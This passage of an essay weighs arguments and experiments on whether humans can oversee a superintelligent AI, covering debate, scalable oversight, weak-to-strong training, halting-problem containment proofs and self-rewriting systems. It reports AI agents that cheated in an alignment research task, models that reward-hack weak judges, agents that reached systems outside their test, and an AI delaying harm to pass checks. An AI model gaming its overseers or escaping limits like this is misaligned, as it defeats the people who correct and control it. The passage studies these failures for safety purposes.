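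He supports the claim with a theorem about compression. He treats a decision, together with the model that produced it, as a string of binary digits, and a useful explanation as a shorter string that keeps all the relevant information. There are eight strings of three digits and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter version. The same holds at every length, so some decisions must lack a useful explanation.

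The theorem shows that some strings are incompressible, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. Neural networks work by finding patterns in data, and patterns make compression possible. The argument also assumes that an explanation has to preserve everything, but it only needs to include what is relevant to the question. Suppose the bank reruns the network with the applicant's income £5,000 higher and nothing else changed, and the network approves the loan. The bank can then tell her that £5,000 more would have been enough. That answer leaves out nearly everything about the network, yet it is accurate and she can act on it. It wouldn't reveal that the network also penalises her postcode, because nobody asked about that. With a superintelligence, people may not know which questions to ask.

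Yampolskiy adds that no human could understand some accurate explanations. He suggests that a concept requiring an IQ of 250 is out of reach because nobody has ever scored that high. This argument is weak because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure the difficulty of ideas. His chess example is better. The explanation for an engine's queen sacrifice could be that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three legal replies at each of the 11 turns before mate, the full proof contains 3 to the power 11, or 177,147, lines. No person would read them all, but a short program could check every line, and a person could read the program. People can sometimes establish that an answer is right without understanding how the AI found it.

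*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person deciding whether to accept a language model's answer. The person relies only on whether the answer passes a set of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through, and doesn't need to see inside the model. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten checks. However, somebody has to devise the checks, which is much easier for a chess problem than for a plan to reorganise an economy.

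### Two results from cybernetics

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, studied what a regulator needs in order to keep a system stable. His law of requisite variety concerns the number of different states that a thing can take, usually measured in bits, so that eight states amount to three bits. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes that matter, V(D) is the variety of disturbances and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is the reduction in variety from buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances passively, such as insulation in a house. If there are 16 possible disturbances (four bits), the regulator has four responses (two bits) and buffering removes one bit, then V(E) is at least 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit. At least two outcomes therefore remain possible, and one of them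 may be bad. The regulator would need eight responses (three bits) to hold the system to a single outcome.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from 1970, holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy combines the two results to argue that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, and that they can't because it is more complex than they are and faces a nearly unlimited range of possibilities.

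The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved only that good regulators without unnecessary complexity are models. Even then, the model can leave out most of the detail. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) likewise holds that a regulator's model has to capture key functional elements and can't simply be a copy.

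Virgo and his colleagues prove a replacement theorem. They specify a "good set" of acceptable states, such as room temperatures between 19°C and 25°C. A regulator is good if there is some collection of states, all within the good set, that the system never leaves once it starts there. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but those beliefs may be trivial. A locked steel box, for example, keeps its contents inside whatever they do, and the only belief one could attribute to it is that the contents are somewhere in the box.

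Critics therefore answer that a controller needn't match the whole system if it limits what the system can affect. In Ashby's formula, reducing V(D) or increasing K lowers V(E), just as giving the regulator more responses does. Suppose an agent can devise millions of schemes for spending its owner's money, but the bank declines every payment above £100 and freezes the account after ten payments. The owner can't lose more than £1,000, even though the bank has only a handful of responses and no model of the agent's reasons.

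Yampolskiy replies that a general intelligence has to create new knowledge, and that people can't restrict the range of its outputs without losing the generality they wanted. Strict limits do make a system less useful. An agent with a £100 spending limit can't buy a factory, even for good reasons. The limits also have to cover every way the system can affect the world, and in July the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached systems outside their test. The loss of usefulness is a reason to expect people to loosen the limits, but it doesn't prove that limits can't work. A later section covers whether institutions could keep them in place.

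Ashby was more hopeful about his law than Yampolskiy is. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby compared it to the conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion but was also very useful to engineers. He hoped that recognising the limit would lead scientists to new strategies for complex systems. One such strategy is to increase the overseer's variety by giving her machines of her own.

### Debate between models

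In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Yampolskiy was surprised that anyone would make people the targets of competing AI explanations, since an advanced AI could tailor its lies to the listener.

The chess example illustrates the theoretical case for debate. The judge can't read 177,147 lines of play, but she can ask the debater who denies the checkmate to choose the reply that escapes it. The other debater answers with a move, and they continue in turn. After 12 moves, the judge can see whether there is a checkmate on the board. If both sides play optimally, this one line is enough to show who is right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the general result that, with optimal play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the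 class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters don't always play optimally, and most questions don't end in a result as easy to check as a checkmate.

Experiments with human judges give debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, in three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single AI advocate left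 it roughly unchanged (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The debates corrected many false beliefs, but a judge who is right 58 per cent of the time is not reliable enough for important decisions.

Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In three pairings the critic helped, mostly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. In the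 other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are few. If they are right, a superintelligent critic would easily be better than the judge at spotting errors, but the judge would still have to be able to check the critic's claims.

Developers would also like to use debate in training, where a model may learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent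 and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and reached 77.3 per cent with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the two.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but made the critiques somewhat less clear. The researchers could see the problem because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have in the cases where debate is most needed.

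### How oversight changes with the gap

These experiments involve fairly small gaps in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied larger ones by having models of varying strength play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. It measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time. It estimated that oversight of an AI 400 points ahead of the original overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding malicious code and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape. All four rates were lower against stronger systems.

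The estimates cover oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding stages helps only up to a point, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage at the oversight game over an AI of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. Against an AI 400 points ahead in general ability, a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages of 200 points, each has a 76 per cent chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58 per cent. With four stages of 100 points, each has an 85 per cent chance, but the chance that all four succeed is only 52 per cent.

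Engels and colleagues compare this with a US safety standard for nuclear reactors, which requires the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. None of the four games comes close to meeting that standard. But the results don't support the view that greater intelligence always defeats oversight. In the debate game, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. Extra intelligence also stops helping in some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players will always draw. People who design oversight can look for tasks that favour the overseer. However, a simulated escape run by a language model is only loose evidence about a real one.

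### Training a strong model with a weak one

Another approach has a weak model teach a stronger one, as people would have to teach a superintelligence. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 result that started this research, in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from the imperfect labels of a model at the level of GPT-2 and far outperformed it. The standard measure is how much of the gap between the weak teacher's score and the score the strong model would get with correct labels is recovered. If those scores are 60 and 80 per cent, a recovered share of 0.23 means that the strong model scores 64.6 per cent.

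Two researchers achieved that share after seven days of tuning earlier methods, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which it had not been designed for. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, the gain was within the margin of error.

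Some of the agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but Anthropic warns that such agents could eventually produce an "alien science" whose results people can't verify. Yampolskiy raises a similar worry about explanations people can't understand.

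The training can also fail when the strong model is given unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a strong model trained with the plain method often performed worse on such data than its weak supervisors. Their alternative, which learns how much to rely on each of several supervisors, beat other methods by more than 30 per cent on such data. These failures matter because a superintelligence would be most useful, and most dangerous, in situations unlike those in its training. The experiments also provide little evidence about a strong model that is trying to mislead its supervisors, since none of these models had a reason to.

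### Reading a model's internal workings

If overseers could see what a model was computing, they would depend less on its answers and arguments. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest thing to read, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Overseers can instead examine the hidden states, the long lists of numbers a network computes between input and output.

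Researchers can extract some useful facts this way. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that reads a weak teacher's hidden states and predicts which of its labels are correct. Training the strong model only on the trusted labels worked nearly as well as training it on the correct answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes one of the methods that Anthropic's agents found, which reads the strong model instead. It searches each layer, without any labels, for a "truth direction", a pattern in the model's internal values that separates right answers from wrong ones, and gives most weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. Combined with some further training, the method recovered 93% of the performance gap.

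These results are evidence against the idea that a less capable overseer can't read a network's internal workings at all. But they fall far short of fully explaining how a model reaches its decisions, let alone what its goals are. The truth direction came from a model with about four billion parameters, small by current standards, and the task was to say which of two chat responses was better. The method also didn't identify which end of the direction meant "true". It used the end that agreed with the weak teacher on most examples, so if the teacher had been wrong more often than right, the true and false labels would have been swapped.

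## What computability theory proves about checking an AI for safety

Overseers who can't follow a model's reasoning might instead try to prove, before anyone runs its program, that it will never do harm. An AI is a computer program, so limits on what people can prove about programs in general are relevant to it. Mathematicians have known of one such limit since the 1930s. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses it to argue that nobody can build a perfect safety check for a superintelligence. The theorem is sound, but it implies less about any particular AI than the paper's title suggests.

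### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches zero never does. To solve the halting problem, you would need a single procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on a given input. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow or never. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a tiny program, with only six internal states, that takes more than 10 to the power 36,534 steps to stop.

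Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose someone has written a perfect halting checker. She can use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if the checker answers "stops" and stopping if it answers "runs for ever". If she gives Contrary its own text, the checker's answer about Contrary will be wrong either way, so the checker can't be perfect. The halting problem is therefore undecidable.

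Many programs are still easy to classify, including the two counting programs. The proof shows only that every checker fails on at least one program, and its example is a program built from the checker itself.

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Correctly identifying prime numbers is one such property. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to decide, such as whether the program is under 100 lines long or contains a particular instruction.

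### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and its data and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people. Pick any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

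The first step can't hurt anyone because T is sealed off, and the second step happens only if the first one finishes. The new program therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I, so checking it for harm would also show whether T stops. Because this works for every T and I, a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No perfect harm checker can therefore exist.

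This proof does not depend on intelligence or on what harm is. It would work just as well if the second step printed the letter Q instead of causing harm. To connect the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, that the data it receives may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They conclude that no procedure can decide whether it will do harm, just as none can decide this for all programs.

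They also define containment strictly. A control strategy must stop the superintelligence from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all the harm it could do, but would not count as containment under this definition.

### The Goldbach program

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint released before peer review, gives a simple example of how the theorem applies beyond contrived programs. In the example, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one's code to decide whether it may run. One rule is that no program may ever open a certain safe.

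The assistant submits a program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. If the program finds one that isn't, it opens the safe. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10 to the power 18, but Pérez-Acle treats the conjecture as unproven. He ran the program for up to a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. He also ran a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and it opened the safe at step 1,001.

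The Goldbach program is either safe or not, and if somebody proved the conjecture, the gatekeeper could admit it. Undecidability means that no single method works for all such programs, which doesn't rule out settling this one. The example does show that a program's safety can depend on a very hard question even when its code is short and clear. The gatekeeper can easily avoid the problem by refusing any program that might open the safe and can't be shown to keep it shut.

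### All programs and the one an engineer builds

After the paper appeared in a journal in January 2021 and attracted press coverage, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem but point out that engineers need to check only the program they intend to run. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable.

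The CSER researchers also question the assumption that connects the theorem to superintelligence. An AI that *can* run any program does not have to run every program it is given, and engineers could build it not to. Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can in effect carry out any computation. But people choose which calculations to do and have reasons for their choices, so nobody concludes that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

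Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to answer this in advance. They acknowledged that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers. But they argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change couldn't be so restricted, because it would have to use a general programming language and take the state of the world as input.

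This fairly describes the techniques available in 2016, but it doesn't prove that better ones are impossible. An operating system also runs whatever programs its users install, and CSER cites the formal verification of an operating system as a success. The engineers only had to prove that the operating system itself would behave correctly, not predict what every program would do. Similarly, someone might prove that an agent can't get around its bank's £100 payment limit, whatever it tries to buy.

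CSER's reply works best for programs that engineers write line by line, and nobody writes the numbers inside a trained neural network that way. CSER recommends writing code that is easier to verify, but acknowledges that complex programs can still have unintended and unforeseen consequences. Its reply therefore refutes the claim that a safety proof is impossible, but doesn't provide such a proof for the systems that companies sell.

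### A checker that may refuse

The theorem does not apply to a gatekeeper who may refuse doubtful programs. For example, she can admit any program that contains no instruction to open the safe, without running it. Similarly, the eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some that would have been harmless.

Pérez-Acle works out what such a gatekeeper can guarantee. The gatekeeper needs a list that contains every program she must admit and none that she must refuse. The list may include or omit other safe programs. If a procedure can always decide whether a program is on the list, the gatekeeper can meet all her obligations and give every program a verdict. One such list consists of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. There are infinitely many, and all are safe and easy to recognise.

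Any such list must leave out infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for a certificate that would put it on the list and opens the safe if it finds one. If the list contains only safe programs, it can't include this one, so the search never ends, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe without being on the list.

Few people would miss that program, but a crude list also excludes ordinary safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested this on small machine models, which can be classified exactly. The simplest safety list, which admits only models that contain no forbidden operation, covered 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. It missed the rest because it is crude, so a better list would cover more. Whether people would accept a similar loss in a commercial AI system is a separate question.

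Pérez-Acle's other main result is that violations are easier to confirm than compliance. If a program opens the safe at step 500, a record of the first 500 steps proves it. No finite record can prove that a program will *never* open the safe, and no other kind of finite evidence can prove this for every safe program. For some rules, such as one requiring that every customer eventually receive an answer, neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed in general. A customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer doesn't guarantee that the next will be answered.

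He therefore advises requiring something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can show whether it did so. This is sensible for many rules, but the most important rule here is a prohibition. If an AI broke the rule "never kill everyone", monitoring could confirm the violation only when it was too late to prevent the deaths.

### Finite machines and time limits

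Turing's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2 to the power m different states. If it runs for that many steps without opening the safe, it must have returned to an earlier state and will keep repeating itself. With enough time, a checker could therefore determine for any real machine whether it will ever open the safe.

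For a machine with 10 bits of memory, the wait is at most 1,024 steps. For one with 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adds that checking a computer this way would take a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking. The finite-machine objection is correct, but it doesn't by itself provide a practical way to check an AI.

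A time limit is more useful. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe in its first T steps, the gatekeeper can check the program by running it for T steps in a sealed copy of the system. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster than this. The proof uses a variant of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code and, if the verdict comes early enough, has time to do the opposite before step T.

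He built this program for eight different gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated all T steps was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, with lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. (He left out programs whose true status he couldn't establish.)

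Longer tests didn't remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also tested a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. The test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length, however long the test ran. These programs published the same endless report in both cases but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test stopped.

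He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that random programs rarely defeat a checker, but a program written to do so always can. This is reassuring about accidents in simple software, but short random programs are a poor model of an AI. Anyone can write a program that waits ten years before opening the safe, and an AI that wanted to pass the test could do the same. A later section covers why an AI might want to pass.

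### Building an AI from parts that always stop

Melo and his colleagues take the theorem as a reason to change how people build AI. If nobody can check an arbitrary finished system, they argue, engineers should start from a small set of parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, and each would come with a guarantee.

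Their main example is a property that neural networks already have. A standard network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations for each output, so it always stops, however many layers it has. Because the input also has a fixed size, a checker could in principle try every input and look at every output. A 20-bit input has about a million possible values, but a message of 125 characters, at eight bits each, takes 1,000 bits, and there are about 10^301 such messages.

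Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output before release. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless standard output that the judge accepts. The system can then never release anything the judge would reject, whatever the network computes. This guarantee doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network, but it is only as good as the judge. They identify writing the judge as the main difficulty, and they point out that a system that stops is not necessarily aligned. Engineers could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system.

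The guarantee also weakens when the network runs in a loop as an agent, because nothing in the network ensures that the loop will end. A judge that examines one output at a time also does not assess the combined effect of a thousand acceptable outputs. Melo and his colleagues would restore the guarantee of stopping with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This would be easy to add to an agent that books flights but harder to impose on one that runs a company, because the owner would want to restart it every time it stopped.

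In another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes that finite, halting machines solve the problem. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but notes that the search may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite, but its roughly 10 to the power 44 positions are too many for anyone to search completely. He uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems.

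The point about long searches is good, although an engineer can sometimes find a short proof that makes the search unnecessary. CSER's objection applies again to the result about all finite systems, since a developer needs to check only the system she is going to run. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that rewrites itself may become a system nobody has checked.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

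Yampolskiy's hardest case is a superintelligence that keeps improving its own design. Gumbau Mezquita models this as a fixed procedure that turns each version of the AI into the next. He proves that if the procedure turns some safe versions into unsafe ones, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety, under certain technical conditions. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status after a rewrite" instead of "is safe". One condition, which real self-modifying software need not meet, is that versions that behave identically have successors that behave identically, even if their code differs.

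Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't fully support his conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. Suppose the coffee company's AI rewrites its pricing method every night for ever. Separate code, which the AI can't alter, then raises any price below £5 to £5 and lowers any price above £10 to £10. The AI's behaviour may never settle, yet anyone can prove that every price will be between £5 and £10. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply when designers restrict the permitted rewrites, though he counts the restriction as a loss of generality. He also writes that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

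*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, studies the gate that decides whether to accept each rewrite. It proves that no automated gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if the proposed versions can be arbitrary programs. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0. The proposed version runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting it therefore lets through a version that is no better, while rejecting it turns down a real improvement.

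A gate that chooses randomly faces the same limit. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome version harder to construct, but that version still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, but this isn't evidence that a person would judge any better.

As with the safe, the gate can avoid one kind of mistake if people tolerate the other. It can require the AI to prove that each rewrite is an improvement, and a simple program can check the proof. The gate then never accepts a bad rewrite, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Moser and colleagues also show that, if "improvement" means a better score within a fixed time limit, a gate with that limit and a fixed number of proposals can find an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

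Because of that qualification, an AI can get steadily worse without the tests showing it. Suppose an AI can do ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each rewrite makes one task fast and breaks another. After the first rewrite, the AI does one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9. After five rewrites, both scores are 5. The gate correctly accepts every rewrite by its own standard, because the measured score rises each time, but the AI gets worse each time. This can happen without any trickery by the AI or any undecidable question. Moser and his colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

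### The limits of a proof

Even a successful proof of safety leaves some doubt, because somebody has to check the proof. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that every verifier must itself be verified, so confidence can rise but never reach 100 per cent. The chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Software verifiers can also contain errors, and he cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 errors per thousand lines of software.

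Gumbau Mezquita gives a formal version of this regress, in which each AI supervisor needs another above it. He argues that any supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must also be a general AI, and is therefore equally hard to certify. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much simpler than the AI that finds them. He grants this when discussing software that comes with its own proof, and notes that the AI would then have to give up safe actions whose proofs were too complex. A small proof checker may still contain an error or run on a faulty chip. Yampolskiy is right that this rules out absolute certainty, but absolute certainty is not possible for bridges or aircraft either.

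A more serious limit is that a proof covers only what its specification mentions. In the theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a single labelled operation, and Pérez-Acle likewise writes that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Real harm rarely comes from an operation labelled as harmful. When the coffee company's agent hid the cancellation page, it used the same editing command it would have used to correct a spelling mistake. A proof that the agent never used a forbidden command would have been valid but would not have protected the customers. This difficulty would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

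### How far the theorem reaches

The abstract of the 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues claims only that "total containment" is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society publicised the paper under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which claims much more than the proof establishes. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* restates the proof alongside several other impossibility arguments and draws the moderate conclusion that people should give up on complete control and put their effort into managing risk.

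The theorem proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. Work by Gumbau Mezquita and by Moser and his colleagues extends this, under stated assumptions, to programs that change themselves. None of these results shows that a particular AI can't be made safe or proven safe, or that it is likely to be dangerous.

The theorem applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off events that end in nuclear war, yet people use their phones without worrying. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence that keeps learning, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

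## The conflict between obeying people and protecting them

Even if engineers could prove that a superintelligence would always meet its specification, somebody would still have to decide what to specify. Most people would want it to obey them and keep them from harm. Yampolskiy writes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". He argues that a superintelligence can't fully do both because people sometimes ask for things that would harm themselves or others.

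### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might treat a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
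- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes her to the gym because it calculates that a workout would do her good.

The car relies more on its own judgement at each step. Explicit control lets the passenger get herself killed, while delegated control may improve her health but gives her no say. Yampolskiy regards the two types of control in between as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human brain to slow the combined system down and eventually have no part in its decisions.

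He accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. This is a large concession, because such a system might well meet the standard of practical control.

The conflict is also narrower than the four labels suggest. A passenger who asks the car to stop doesn't want a lorry to hit it, so pulling onto the hard shoulder serves her wishes better than literal obedience would. Obedience and protection conflict only when she understands the danger and still insists. If she insists on three dangerous orders out of 10,000, a car that refuses only those three still obeys the other 9,997. This is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because a single order could be catastrophic and the system would have to recognise it.

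### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control borrows from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Someone gives the AI a single order, "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so he counts it as uncontrolled either way. He distinguishes this from an impossible order, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because obeying "Disobey!" itself violates the order.

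The logic is sound, but it applies to any agent. A soldier ordered to "Disobey!" can't comply either, and that doesn't show that armies can't be commanded. The order contradicts itself, however intelligent the AI is. Yampolskiy offers the paradox as a proof that *safe* explicit control is impossible, but the paradox doesn't involve safety. An engineer could handle the case by having the AI report the contradiction and do nothing else, and people could still direct, correct and stop it.

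Conflicting orders from different people are a more serious problem. If one parent tells a household AI to let their teenager out and the other tells it to keep her in, both orders make sense, but the AI can follow only one. Somebody has to settle in advance whose order counts. Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so an AI can follow an order literally in a way the person who gave it would hate. These are good reasons to let an AI use some judgement, but they don't show that an AI with judgement must escape control.

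### What an improved humanity would want

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control concerns Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal for what a superintelligence should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew this. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone. The AI works out what people would want if they had more knowledge, quicker minds and the characters they aspire to, and it acts where those wishes agree.

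Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us. He labels present humanity H₀ and the end point of the extrapolation H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. If the AI acts on the values of H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, that imagined population is in charge instead of H₀. H₀ would reject such an abrupt change, so the AI would have to override people or alter them until they agreed. People might not be safe either, since the improved population could decide that it is wrong to create new people. Yampolskiy cites a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a superintelligence concludes, out of benevolence, that future beings would be better off never existing, and acts on that conclusion.

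He adds that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. But an adviser who wanted exactly what Fred wants, and also knew where the diamond is, would be very useful to him.

The amount of conflict depends on how far the AI extrapolates, which Yudkowsky calls distance. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he couldn't understand the conclusion at all. Yampolskiy's objection goes from weak at a short distance to strong at a long one.

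Yudkowsky saw the danger and wanted the AI to be cautious about approving changes and to respond readily to objections. He thought an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, would not justify filling people's lives with it. But it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. His rule also offers some protection against Metzinger's scenario, because an intervention needs more agreement if it rules out more possible futures, and preventing all births would rule out almost every future. But engineers would have to build the rule into the AI correctly, and Yudkowsky called distance and his related measures ad hoc.

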